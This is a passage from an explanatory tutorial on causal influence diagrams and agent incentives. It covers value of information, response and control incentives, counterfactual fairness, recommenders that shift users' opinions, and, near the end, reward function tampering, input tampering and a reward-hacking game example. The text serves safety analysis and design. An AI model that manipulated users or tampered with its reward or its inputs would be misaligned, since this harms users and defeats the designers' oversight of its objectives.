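In the usual notation, rectangles are decision nodes, which stand for choices; ovals are chance nodes, which stand for uncertain facts; and diamonds are utility nodes, which score the outcome. An arrow into a chance node means that the node's probabilities depend on the variable the arrow comes from, and an arrow into a utility node means that the score depends on that variable. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The parents of a decision are therefore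 the agent's observations. The agent may ignore an observation, but it cannot use a variable that has no information link to the decision.

*12.3 Sequential Decisions*, part of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's free online textbook on artificial intelligence, has a small example in which an agent sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. Arrows run from weather to forecast, from forecast to umbrella, and from both weather and umbrella to utility.

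| Weather | Probability | Chance of a sunny forecast | Cloudy | Rainy | Utility with umbrella | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 100 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 70 | 0 |

The model has no probabilities for the umbrella decision because the agent makes that choice. With three forecasts and two choices after each, there are eight deterministic policies. After a rainy forecast, taking the umbrella contributes 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 70 = 14 to expected utility, while leaving it contributes 0.7 × 0.1 × 100 = 7. After a sunny forecast, leaving it contributes 49 and taking it contributes 12.95. After a cloudy forecast, leaving it contributes 14 and taking it contributes 8.05. The optimal policy is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy, which gives an expected utility of 49 + 14 + 14 = 77.

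### From decision analysis to causal models

Much of the work that followed Howard and Matheson's 1984 paper on influence diagrams was about finding optimal policies quickly. It helps to know which observations the agent can ignore, because a yes-or-no decision has 256 possible policies with three yes-or-no observations but only 16 with two. Ross Shachter's "Bayes-ball" algorithm of 1998 looks for observations that can be ignored by following an imaginary ball that passes through some nodes and bounces off others. In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents and gave a graphical test for whether one agent's best policy depends on another's.

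Researchers disagreed about how much of an influence diagram had to be causal. Everitt and colleagues describe the main positions in their 2019 preprint. David Heckerman and Shachter objected in 1995 that the meaning of Pearl's interventions is sometimes unclear, for example when the intervention is to change someone's sex. They preferred to give each possible intervention its own decision node, and required only that anything a decision affects be its descendant. To answer counterfactual questions, they also required the descendants of decisions to be deterministic functions of their parents.

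Philip Dawid replied in 2002 that this forces people to specify functions they may know nothing about. He added that the choice of functions can change the answer, as it did in the recommender example when several dice replaced one. Yet in the same article he described the hybrid model that the incentive papers adopted, which he called a "functional influence diagram".

### CIDs, SCIMs and policies

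*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) defines a causal influence diagram (CID) as a directed acyclic graph with structure nodes (the paper's term for chance nodes), decision nodes and utility nodes. All the arrows reflect the environment's causal structure, including those between variables that the decision does not affect. A CID can have several utility nodes, and the agent maximises the expected value of their sum. Utility nodes cannot have children in this definition, though they could in the 2019 preprint.

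A CID contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds them. It consists of

- a CID in which each variable has finitely many possible values, and those of the utility nodes are real numbers
- a noise variable for every node
- a function for every node except the decisions, which computes the node's value from its parents and its noise
- a probability distribution under which the noise variables are independent.

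A SCIM is defined like an SCM, except that the decision has no function. A policy π supplies that function, which uses the decision's noise term if the agent randomises. Adding π to the other functions of a SCIM M produces an ordinary SCM, written M_π.

The earlier model of inflammatory posts becomes a SCIM if we keep the functions for opinions and clicks and leave the post D without one. The recommender observes nothing, so it can only fix D or pick it at random. Always choosing a neutral post gives 0.3 expected clicks, always choosing an inflammatory one gives 0.6, and tossing a fair coin gives 0.45, so the optimal policy is D = 1 (always inflammatory). Once we use this policy as the function for D, we can again compute the effects of any intervention and any counterfactual, including nested ones.

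Interventions on M_π do not change the policy. Suppose someone made it rain in the umbrella example. Following its old policy, the agent would still leave the umbrella at home after 40 per cent of forecasts, so its expected utility would be 0.6 × 70 = 42. An agent that chose a new policy for a world where it always rains would always take the umbrella and get 70. Similarly, a trained system may respond badly to a change it would handle well after retraining. Some incentive definitions hold the policy fixed and others let the agent choose again, so readers need to check which applies.

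The theorems in *Agent Incentives* cover a single decision. That is enough for a system that makes one prediction from its inputs, and for reinforcement learning if the decision is the choice of a whole policy. For longer sequences of decisions, Jensen and Nielsen (2011) warn in *Probabilistic Decision Graphs for Optimization under Uncertainty* that methods for solving influence diagrams can scale badly with the number of decisions. They also point out that ordinary influence diagrams suit only "symmetric" problems, in which the agent faces the same sequence of observations and choices whatever happens.

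### What an observation is worth

Suppose an agent has to guess whether a variable X is 0 or 1. Both values are equally likely, and the agent's utility is 1 if it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. If the agent observes nothing, every policy has an expected utility of 0.5.

Now let the agent see a signal S that matches X 80 per cent of the time. The arrows are X → S → D, X → U and D → U, where D is the guess and U the utility. Always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 still gives an expected utility of 0.5. Guessing the opposite of the signal gives 0.2 and copying it gives 0.8, so copying the signal is the optimal policy.

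An observation is material if removing its information link would lower the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. The signal is material because removing its link would lower that utility by 0.3. A variable the agent doesn't observe has value of information if it would be material once we added an information link from it to the decision. X has value of information because an agent that could see it would always guess correctly, which would raise expected utility from 0.8 to 1.

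Adding the link doesn't require any other change to the SCIM, because the decision has no function to rewrite. The definition doesn't apply to descendants of the decision, because an agent can't base its choice on a consequence of that choice, and a link from a descendant would create a cycle.

Everitt and colleagues treat value of information as something a variable either has or lacks, whereas textbooks usually treat it as an amount. In *12.4 The Value of Information and Control*, Poole and Mackworth calculate that an agent deciding whether to take an umbrella has an expected utility of 77 if it sees the forecast and 91 if it also sees the weather itself, so seeing the weather is worth 14. The forecast is worth 7, because without it the agent would do best to leave the umbrella at home every day and get 70. A variable's value of information is never negative, since an agent can ignore what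 it learns. It is also the most that the agent should pay for an imperfect sensor of that variable.

Agents may therefore spend resources to get information. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent must decide whether to call the fire department. Calling costs 200, failing to call when there is a fire costs 5,000, and checking for smoke first costs 20. Under the optimal policy, the agent checks for smoke when it receives a report of people leaving the building.

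Even if a model has no such action, value of information on an unobserved variable can be a warning. The 2019 preprint gives two reasons. The agent may infer the variable from what it does observe, as the guessing agent infers X from the signal. It may also find a way of observing the variable that isn't in the model, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

### Requisite observations and the graphical test

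Often the graph alone shows that an observation is useless. An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every utility node that is a descendant of the decision. In symbols,

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

where Pa^D is the set of the decision's parents, U^D is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision, and "\ {X}" means leaving X out of the conditioning set. Otherwise, X is requisite. Utility nodes that the decision can't influence don't count, because learning about them doesn't help the agent choose.

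Theorem 9 of *Agent Incentives* extends this to variables the agent doesn't yet observe. A graph "admits" value of information for X if X has value of information in at least one SCIM with that graph. According to the theorem, if X is not a descendant of D, a CID with a single decision D admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite once we add the link X → D.

The preprint's fitness tracker example shows how to apply the test. A system recommends how many calories a user should eat, and its utility is the user's fitness. Physical activity affects both the user's fitness and the step count from a tracker. The system receives the step count and the walking distance that the tracker estimates from that count.

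We test the walking distance by conditioning on the recommendation and the step count. The path from distance to fitness runs back through the step count to physical activity and then forward to fitness. Conditioning on the step count blocks this path, so the distance is nonrequisite. We test the step count by conditioning on the recommendation and the distance. The path step count ← physical activity → fitness is open, so the step count is requisite. Physical activity is a parent of fitness, so the graph admits value of information for it too. The graph also admits value of information for dirty gym clothes, which don't affect fitness but are evidence of exercise the tracker may have missed.

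When a graph contains a collider, an observation that is useless on its own can become useful alongside another. Suppose someone tosses a gold coin and a silver coin, and a lamp lights up if they land the same way. The agent sees the gold coin and the lamp, and earns 1 for correctly guessing how the silver coin landed. The gold coin has no effect on the silver coin or the reward. An agent that saw only the gold coin or only the lamp would be right half the time, but an agent that sees both is always right. In the graph, the lamp is a collider between the coins, so observing it opens the path from the gold coin to the utility. A designer who wants to keep a system from using a piece of information therefore has to consider it together with everything else the system sees.

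### Why completeness needs a separate proof

The theorem is that the test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if X is nonrequisite, it has no value in any SCIM with that graph. This property follows from d-separation, and other researchers had proved it by 2001. Completeness means that if X is requisite, it has value in some SCIM with that graph, so no test based only on the graph could correctly rule out more variables.

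D-separation is complete in the sense that if two variables are d-connected, at least one distribution that fits the graph makes them dependent. Everitt and colleagues explain that completeness for value of information doesn't follow from this. Dependence means only that learning X changes the probabilities of different utilities. The average utility may stay the same, and even if it changes, the agent may have no better decision to make.

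The gap appears if the guessing agent also receives a weaker signal, which matches X 70 per cent of the time and errs independently of the 80 per cent signal. The stronger signal is right about 90 per cent of the time when the two agree and about 63 per cent of the time when they disagree. The weaker signal changes how confident the agent should be, but following the stronger one is always best, so expected utility stays at 0.8. The weaker signal is therefore not material, even though it is d-connected to utility and statistically dependent on it.

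Completeness requires only that it be material in some other model with the same graph, and raising its accuracy to 90 per cent would give such a model. Everitt and colleagues prove the general result by building such a model for any graph in which X is requisite. They take an open path from X to the utility and set each hidden variable at a fork on the path to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each collider shows the product of the two hidden variables on either side of it, as the lamp does for the coins. The utility is the agent's decision multiplied by the hidden variable nearest the utility. The agent can work out that variable by multiplying its observations together, and so always earn 1. Without X, the remaining observations carry no information about the variable, and no policy earns more than 0 on average.

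Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen tried to prove completeness in 1999. Everitt and colleagues argue that this proof showed only that utility depends on X, which leaves the gap just described. They also point out that the earlier criterion, taken literally, conditions on all the agent's observations, including the one being tested. An observation in the conditioning set is d-separated from everything, so every observation would count as useless. Two other groups independently proved the correct result in 2020.

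The weaker signal also shows that a graph can overstate which information is valuable to an agent. The 2019 preprint acknowledges this problem but suggests that a theorem by Christopher Meek might limit it. Meek showed that almost all distributions make d-connected variables dependent, and the preprint says that a similar result probably holds for incentives. That looks too optimistic for value of information. The weaker signal has no value at any accuracy between 50 and 80 per cent, so its lack of value doesn't depend on a rare coincidence, such as two effects cancelling exactly. To find out whether a requisite observation has value, an analyst has to put numbers into the model.

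Testing observations one at a time can mislead in the opposite direction. If both signals are 80 per cent accurate, the agent does as well with either one as with both, so neither is material, but removing both would lower its expected utility from 0.8 to 0.5. It is safe to delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations together, because Everitt and colleagues prove that some optimal policy ignores all of these observations at once. Their tests for response incentives and value of control start from the graph that remains.

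### How much of this depends on causality

Everitt and colleagues note that none of the results on materiality and value of information requires a causal diagram. We could reverse the arrow between weather and forecast if we also changed the probabilities to match. A sunny forecast would then have a probability of 0.535, and rain would follow it 8 per cent of the time. Every combination of weather and forecast would be as likely as before, so the optimal policy would still earn 77 and seeing the weather would still be worth 14.

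However, the reversed diagram would be wrong about interventions, because it implies that tampering with the forecast changes the chance of rain. Analysing response and control incentives requires arrows that point from cause to effect, because these incentives concern what happens when variables change. Basic probability and d-separation are enough for readers who only want to understand value of information.

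### Textbooks on decision networks

Four large textbooks cover both decision networks and causality, but in separate chapters. They are *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, *Probabilistic Graphical Models* by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman, Kevin Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics*, and Poole and Mackworth's book.

| Book | Decisions | Causality |
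|---|---|---|
| Poole and Mackworth, third edition | Sections 12.2–12.4 | Chapter 11 |
| Russell and Norvig, fourth edition | Sections 16.5 and 16.6 | Section 13.5 |
| Koller and Friedman | Chapters 22 and 23 | Chapter 21 |
| Murphy | Chapter 34 | Section 4.7 and chapter 36 |

Poole and Mackworth's book is the best place for most readers to start. *12.2 One-Off Decisions* introduces the diagrams with a delivery robot that chooses its route and whether to wear protective pads, and the next two sections contain the umbrella and fire examples. The causality chapter begins with interventions and d-separation, and *11.3 Inferring Causality* applies the back-door criterion and the do-calculus. However, *11.1 Probabilistic Causal Models* uses "structural causal model" for a model that gives each variable a conditional probability, without requiring a function and a noise term. Such probabilities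 don't determine counterfactuals, as we saw with the two models that agreed on every experiment, so the *Primer* or *Elements* is a better source for the definition of an SCM.

Russell and Norvig's book covers decision networks, the value of information and causal networks in one section each, which is enough for someone who already owns it. The section numbers in the table match the contents listed by the bookseller Eyrolles. In the global edition, the sections on decisions are 15.5 and 15.6.

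Koller and Friedman go much deeper. According to the contents on TextbookRush, their causality chapter includes counterfactual queries, and the next two chapters cover utilities, decision trees, influence diagrams and ways to find optimal policies. Their book is the one for readers who want to work on algorithms for influence diagrams. Murphy's book is a reference for people already working in machine learning. Section 4.7 introduces structural causal models and counterfactuals in a few pages, long before the chapters on decisions and causality near the end.

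## Response incentives and control incentives

Value of information concerns what an agent would gain by knowing more. Response incentives concern which changes in the world the agent's decisions respond to. Value of control and instrumental control incentives concern what the agent would gain by changing things itself. Everitt and colleagues define each concept using causal ideas that take some study, then prove that readers can test for it by looking for a directed path in the diagram.

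### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable X if changing X would change the decision in at least one case. In symbols, there is an intervention do(X=x) and a setting ε of the noise for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X. The definition compares two values of the decision under the same noise, so a reader needs to know about structural causal models and potential responses to follow it.

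The agent chooses its policy before the intervention, so it can't adapt the policy to the intervention. In their 2023 post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who reads the weather forecast and decides whether to water his lawn. His decision responds to the forecast, and also to the weather if the forecast tracks it. It doesn't respond to whether his newspaper has arrived, which he sees but has no reason to consider, or to the groundwater level, which can't affect anything he sees.

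A response incentive on X requires that a change in X can affect what the agent observes, and that the agent has a reason to use that information. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations, which d-separation shows to be useless, gives a graph called the minimal reduction. A diagram with one decision D admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D.

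To see why the test is sound, suppose there is no such path. Some optimal policy ignores every nonrequisite observation, and under that policy a change in X cannot affect the decision. Because this optimal policy doesn't respond to X, X has no response incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove the other direction with the same kind of model they use in their proof about value of information, but with X acting like a sensor's power switch. When the switch is off, the reading is blank, so the agent's decision must change in some cases.

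Designers want some response incentives, such as one on a shutdown button. But a response incentive doesn't guarantee the right response, because an agent that reacted to the button by disabling it would also be responding. The 2023 post lists how to get appropriate responses as future work.

### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. The predictor's utility is its accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. Gender has no effect on grades in the diagram, and race is not one of the predictor's inputs.

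Gender is nonrequisite because it gives no further information about accuracy once the school and the prediction are known. The school is requisite, so the minimal reduction removes the link from gender but keeps the path race → high school → predicted grade. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though gender is an input to the predictor and race is not.

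Race nevertheless has no value of information. In this diagram it affects grades only through the school, so adding race as an input would not improve a predictor that already uses the school. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, race can no longer influence the prediction, but adding it as an input would now make the prediction more accurate.

Some invented numbers show the size of each effect. Half of applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and each has a random number from 1 to 10. Members of group A attend school 1 if their number is 8 or less, and members of group B attend it if theirs is 2 or less. Everyone else attends school 2. At school 1, 70 per cent of students get high grades, compared with 30 per cent at school 2.

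| | Predictor sees the school | Predictor doesn't see the school |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Best possible accuracy if it also saw race | 70% | 62% |
| Applicants whose prediction would change if their race did | 60% | None |

Without the school, every policy is right half the time, including one that predicts high grades for men and low grades for women. Gender still has no response incentive, because other optimal policies ignore it, but the objective does not penalise the sexist policy either. The absence of a response incentive means only that the agent can do equally well without responding to a variable.

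### Counterfactual fairness

The grade predictor matters to researchers on fairness because of a definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute, such as race, if

Pr(D_a′ = d | pa^D, a) = Pr(D = d | pa^D, a)

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and every set of observations pa^D that can occur with a. In words, take a person with a known race and known observations. If their race had been different, each decision would have been as likely as before.

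Checking this takes the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Suppose an applicant from group A attended school 1, so the predictor expects a high grade. Their number must be between 1 and 8. Had they been in group B, they would have attended school 1 only if that number was 1 or 2, which has a 1/4 chance. The predictor would therefore have predicted a low grade with a 3/4 chance, so its policy is counterfactually unfair.

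Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that unfairness is possible only if the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. In the first version of the grade predictor, race and gender are both ancestors of the decision, but only race has a response incentive, so the predictor would lose accuracy by being fair with respect to race.

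Withholding the school removes the incentive, but in our example it makes the predictor no better than a coin toss. It also gives race value of information. If the university later adds an input that correlates with race, such as a postcode, using it may make the predictor more accurate. A designer who checks only for response incentives would miss this risk.

Whether the original predictor is unfair is a separate question. Critics of counterfactual fairness say it is too strict, because race may influence a decision through something the decision-maker can legitimately consider. Carey and colleagues discuss this objection in their 2020 preprint, using the example of a model that estimates drivers' accident risk from their address. They suggest treating an attribute as a concern only if it has both a response incentive and value of information. By that standard, race is not a concern in either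 version of the grade predictor, because it meets only one of the two conditions in each. This standard therefore clears the university without addressing the dispute about the school. Later work by Ashurst and colleagues, which Carey's thesis cites, instead gives a criterion for effects along particular paths, leaving people to decide which paths are unfair.

### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could earn more by choosing how that variable behaves. The definition is

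max_π E_π[U] < max_(π, g^X) E_π[U_(g^X)]

On the left, the agent chooses only its policy π. On the right, it also chooses a new function g^X for X, which may depend on X's existing parents and noise. Replacing X's function in this way is a soft intervention. The definition needs a soft intervention because fixing X at a single value can destroy useful information.

In the earlier umbrella example, the agent's best expected utility was 77. If it could make the forecast always match the weather, its expected utility would rise to 91. If it could only set the forecast to a fixed value, such as "sunny", the forecast would carry no information about the weather and its expected utility would fall to 70. If it could control the weather, it could stop the rain, leave the umbrella at home and get 100.

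A diagram admits value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. The soundness proof again uses an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. Such a policy still exists after the agent chooses a new function for X. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to utility, the new function doesn't change that policy's expected utility, so the agent could have achieved the same without it. Mr Jones's newspaper does not meet the condition because its only path to the grass runs through his decision, along a link that the minimal reduction deletes.

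In the earlier recommender, expected clicks per user are 0.3 + 0.1D + 0.4O, where D is 1 for an inflammatory post and O is 1 for a shifted opinion. Its best policy is to show inflammatory posts, which shifts the opinions of half of users and gets 0.6 clicks per user. If it could shift everyone's opinion, it would get 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8, so opinion has value of control.

In Everitt and colleagues' fuller diagram, the user's original opinions have value of control, even though the recommender cannot change them. Value of control is therefore most useful for anticipating what a system might try to influence if it found a way.

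### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can affect the variable through its decision. X has one, given observations pa^D, if for every optimal policy π*

E_π*[U_(X_d) | pa^D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa^D]

The right-hand side is the agent's ordinary expected utility. The left-hand side is its expected utility when its decision has the usual effects on everything except X, which takes the value it would have had under another decision d. The formula doesn't specify how to choose d, but Carey and colleagues' older version requires the two sides to differ for at least one alternative decision.

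The definition of an instrumental control incentive is the only one that needs nested counterfactuals. For the recommender, we already calculated that an inflammatory post gets 0.6 clicks, but would get only 0.4 if users kept the opinions they would have had after a neutral post. These numbers differ, so opinion has an instrumental control incentive.

The 2023 post gives an easier way to picture this, in which the agent makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. X has an instrumental control incentive if the first copy affects utility.

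The graphical test is whether the original graph has a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node. If no directed path leads from D to X, then X_d is the same as X. If none leads from X to utility, then changing X does not affect utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal. The utility node itself passes the test, so clicks also have an instrumental control incentive.

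Because the definition uses "≠", it also covers influence that lowers the agent's utility. Suppose inflammatory posts attract clicks directly but lose a few by changing opinions. The recommender would do better if its posts did not change opinions, but the two sides still differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The sign of the difference shows whether the agent benefits from its influence.

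To determine whether that influence is the reason for the decision, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no effect on the variable. Our recommender would not, because with opinions held at their unshifted values, an inflammatory post would still get 0.4 clicks against 0.3 for a neutral one. But suppose inflammatory posts directly reduced clicks by 0.05 instead of raising them by 0.1. The recommender would still choose them, because they would get 0.45 clicks with the change in opinions. With opinions held fixed, they would get only 0.25, and the recommender would switch to neutral posts. Opinion has an instrumental control incentive in both cases, but the recommender chooses inflammatory posts because of their effect on opinions only in the second.

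### Reading a diagram

As with value of information, a diagram admits one of these incentives if at least one SCIM with that graph has it. The incentive is therefore impossible without the required path, but the real system may lack the incentive even when the path is present. For the earlier agent with two signals, the diagram admits a response incentive on the weaker signal, even though the agent does best by ignoring that signal.

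| | Causal notion in the definition | Graph for the test | Directed path to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response incentive | Potential response | Minimal reduction | From X to the decision |
| Value of control | Soft intervention | Minimal reduction | From X to utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | Nested counterfactual | Original graph | From the decision through X to utility |

The tests are much easier to apply than the definitions are to understand. Carey and colleagues illustrate them with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test performance, which is the lecturer's utility, both directly and through attendance. Illness and the number of graduate students also affect attendance. Before deciding, the lecturer knows the number of graduate students and has seen the reviews of a recent paper. The reviews have nothing to do with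 the test, so the minimal reduction drops them. The rest is a matter of following arrows:

| | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graduate students | Yes | Yes | No |
| Student illness | No | Yes | No |
| Paper reviews | No | No | No |
| Attendance | No | Yes | Yes |

Someone who knows d-separation can fill in this table without having studied nested counterfactuals. They would need the definitions to explain what a "yes" means, or to check whether it still holds once the diagram is given specific functions and probabilities.

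### Changing what the recommender is rewarded for

The fix described earlier rewards the recommender for the clicks it would get if users kept their original opinions, which is 0.3 + 0.1D in our example. Opinion no longer affects utility, so it has neither value of control nor an instrumental control incentive. But the inflammatory post still earns 0.4 and the neutral one 0.3, so the recommender keeps showing inflammatory posts, and half of users still change their opinions.

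The change in opinion is now a side effect. Removing the incentive changes the recommender's behaviour only if the effect on opinions was what made the inflammatory post worth choosing. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives an example in which the behaviour changes. A recommender plans five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click on. They have a 50 per cent chance of clicking on each cat post they see. They have only a 40 per cent chance of clicking on the first panda post, but if they do, they become a panda enthusiast and click on all the rest. Five panda posts get an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts get about 0.97. If the reward ignores the new enthusiasm, the panda posts count for only about 0.66 clicks, so the recommender shows cats.

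Carey's thesis also defines an impact incentive, to cover side effects. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it by more than some chosen amount from where a baseline policy would have left it. The graphical test is that the variable and a utility node are both descendants of the decision, though they need not be on the same path. With neutral posts as the baseline, opinion passes this test under both rewards.

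Designers can penalise side effects to prevent them. Suppose the recommender earns one point for each click and loses one for each user whose opinion shifts. An inflammatory post now earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 on average, so the neutral post is better at 0.3. The penalty also creates an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the recommender earns more by leaving opinions unchanged. An instrumental control incentive is therefore not always a sign of danger.

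Carey recommends ignoring the effect on opinions when designers object to deliberate manipulation but don't mind if users discover new interests. He recommends a penalty when designers want to keep opinions near a known baseline, for example because politically motivated creators are pushing users towards extremism.

The first remedy is an example of a path-specific objective, which rewards an agent only for effects along chosen paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar et al., 2022) shows that this can remove an instrumental control incentive, and that several earlier safety proposals work in the same way. It also shows that these methods depend on assumptions. One difficulty is that nobody can observe the clicks a user would have made if their opinions had never changed. Carey points to work by Carroll and colleagues that infers these clicks from gradual changes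 in users' behaviour, given further assumptions.

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, show how this can go wrong in a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents who carry an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the opponent's weapon and buys one. The designers try to stop this by rewarding the matching system for the purchases it would expect if the player's ranking of the weapons had stayed the same.

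Suppose a cheap sword and an expensive mace are equally good. A player who loses to a mace starts to rank maces too highly, but also learns how to use one. These two changes always occur together in the game's records. A model in which the new skill causes the player to buy maces therefore fits the records as well as one in which the ranking does. If the system learns the first model, holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its behaviour, and it keeps steering players towards the mace.

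One of the paper's authors replied that the lack of a control incentive had never meant that a variable was safe from influence. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond a side effect, since the agent could learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. Armstrong and Gorman are right about the practical problem. Their example doesn't contradict the graphical test, because the system in it maximises a learned estimate of the reward in the diagram, not the reward itself, and the data can't show whether that estimate is correct. Carey and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2020, that the absence of an incentive means little if one variable can act as a proxy for another.

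### Objections to the whole approach

Incentive analysis requires the analyst to know the causal graph. Records of the agent's behaviour may not be enough to determine the graph, even if they cover every policy. Suppose inflammatory posts shifted every user's opinion and neutral posts shifted nobody's. The pattern of clicks would then be the same whether clicks depended only on opinions or only on posts. The agent would have an instrumental control incentive on opinion only in the first case, and to tell the two cases apart, the analyst would need to see what happens when opinions are changed without changing the post.

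Everitt and colleagues reply that designers know many of the arrows because they built the system. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* lists three sources for a causal diagram: a standard template for a type of problem, prior knowledge, and an algorithm that learns the graph from data. Templates help with incentive analysis because many reinforcement learning systems share a basic structure. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates another step with an algorithm that adds utility nodes according to which variables contribute value of their own, but the algorithm needs a causal graph as input.

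Carey also describes situations where the method is of little use. Researchers with plenty of experimental data can measure fairness or safety directly, so they don't need a graphical test. And some environments don't have a fixed graph, because what causes what depends on earlier events.

Two correct diagrams of the same system can imply different incentives. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to predict the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. If we treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the next state of its environment has an instrumental control incentive, because actions affect reward through it. If we treat only the part that picks actions as the agent, its utility is the prediction, which depends on the current state and the action. The incentive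 on the next state then disappears, although the system is the same and may influence that state just as effectively. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify a system as safe on the grounds that a path is missing from its diagram. A sensible precaution is to draw the diagram with the largest plausible agent and the reward that training uses.

The tests are better for ruling incentives out than for ranking the ones that remain, because a graph without numbers doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The 2023 post lists the degree of an agent's influence as an open question.

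The assumption that agents are optimal becomes more realistic as systems become more capable, but even capable systems make mistakes. In Carey's example, a lock opens with the combination 9–9, and an agent sets the digits in sequence. If it sets the first digit to 9, the second digit has an instrumental control incentive, but if it sets the first to 8, no choice of second digit can open the lock. Carey defines four versions of each incentive for sequences of decisions, depending on whether the other decisions are optimal and whether the incentive must hold for all such policies or just one. The graphical tests can still rule out all four.

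They are less reliable when other agents adapt. An adversary who knows that an agent has extra information may act more cautiously, which can leave the agent worse off for having it.

A deeper objection is that trained systems may not pursue their reward at all. In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that a trained system need not pursue it. If so, putting the training reward in the utility node may misdescribe the system's goal.

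Part of incentive analysis still holds despite this objection. If shifting opinions gets a recommender more clicks, and it happens to shift some during training, then training reinforces that behaviour whatever the system's goals are. Removing the instrumental control incentive removes that reinforcement. However, we can't use the analysis to predict whether the behaviour will ever occur during training, or whether the system will acquire some other goal. An analyst who suspects a particular goal can put it in the utility node instead, but the diagram doesn't show which goal to suspect.

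Researchers still use the framework. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses CIDs to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), the computer scientist Jipu Su classes Everitt and colleagues' work as descriptive because it derives the agent's incentives from a given causal graph. Su instead proposes to install incentives in personal AI agents and measure whether their behaviour changes.

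In 240 runs with two language models, Su found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the agents succeeded. Changing the agents' resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. Extra resources can improve an agent's results without affecting what it is trying to achieve, so this experiment doesn't show whether agents follow the incentives in a CID. A direct test would be to train one recommender on actual clicks and another on clicks predicted from users' original opinions, then compare how much each one changed its users' opinions.

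## Reward tampering analysed with causal diagrams

The recommender in the earlier examples could influence its users, but not the system that counted their clicks. An agent with access to the counter could raise its reward without attracting any clicks. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses which kinds of agent would gain by interfering with their own reward, and how to design agents that would not. The paper is a good test for someone who has read the recommended parts of the *Primer*, because it involves little calculation and most of its arguments consist of following arrows in causal diagrams.

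In the paper, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. This definition is slightly narrower than that of an instrumental control incentive, which also covers influence that lowers the agent's utility. The graphical test for both is whether a directed path runs from a decision through the variable to a reward.

### A reward function that can change

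A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each time step t, the environment is in a state S_t, and the agent receives a reward R_t that depends on the state and chooses an action A_t. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. In a diagram with three time steps, arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to S₂, from S₂ and A₂ to S₃, and from each state to its reward.

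In an ordinary MDP, the reward function is part of the definition of the problem, so the agent can't touch it. In a real system, a computer program usually calculates the reward from sensor data, and people may correct the program over time. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish between two rewards:

observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward = R(S_t; Θ*)

Θ_t is the reward function that the system uses at time t, and Θ* is the one that would encourage the task its designers intend. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar distinction in language model training, between the "ground truth" reward and the proxy that developers use in its place, such as a set of automated tests for code.

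Reward function tampering is inappropriate influence on Θ_t. An agent might rewrite the program, which many authors call wireheading, or influence the feedback that people use to train it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the wider field, lists these as separate problems. Input tampering instead corrupts the information that reaches the reward function. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

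Neither category includes an agent that finds a state that the reward function mistakenly scores highly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. The boat gamed its reward function without changing the function or its inputs.

### Rocks and diamonds

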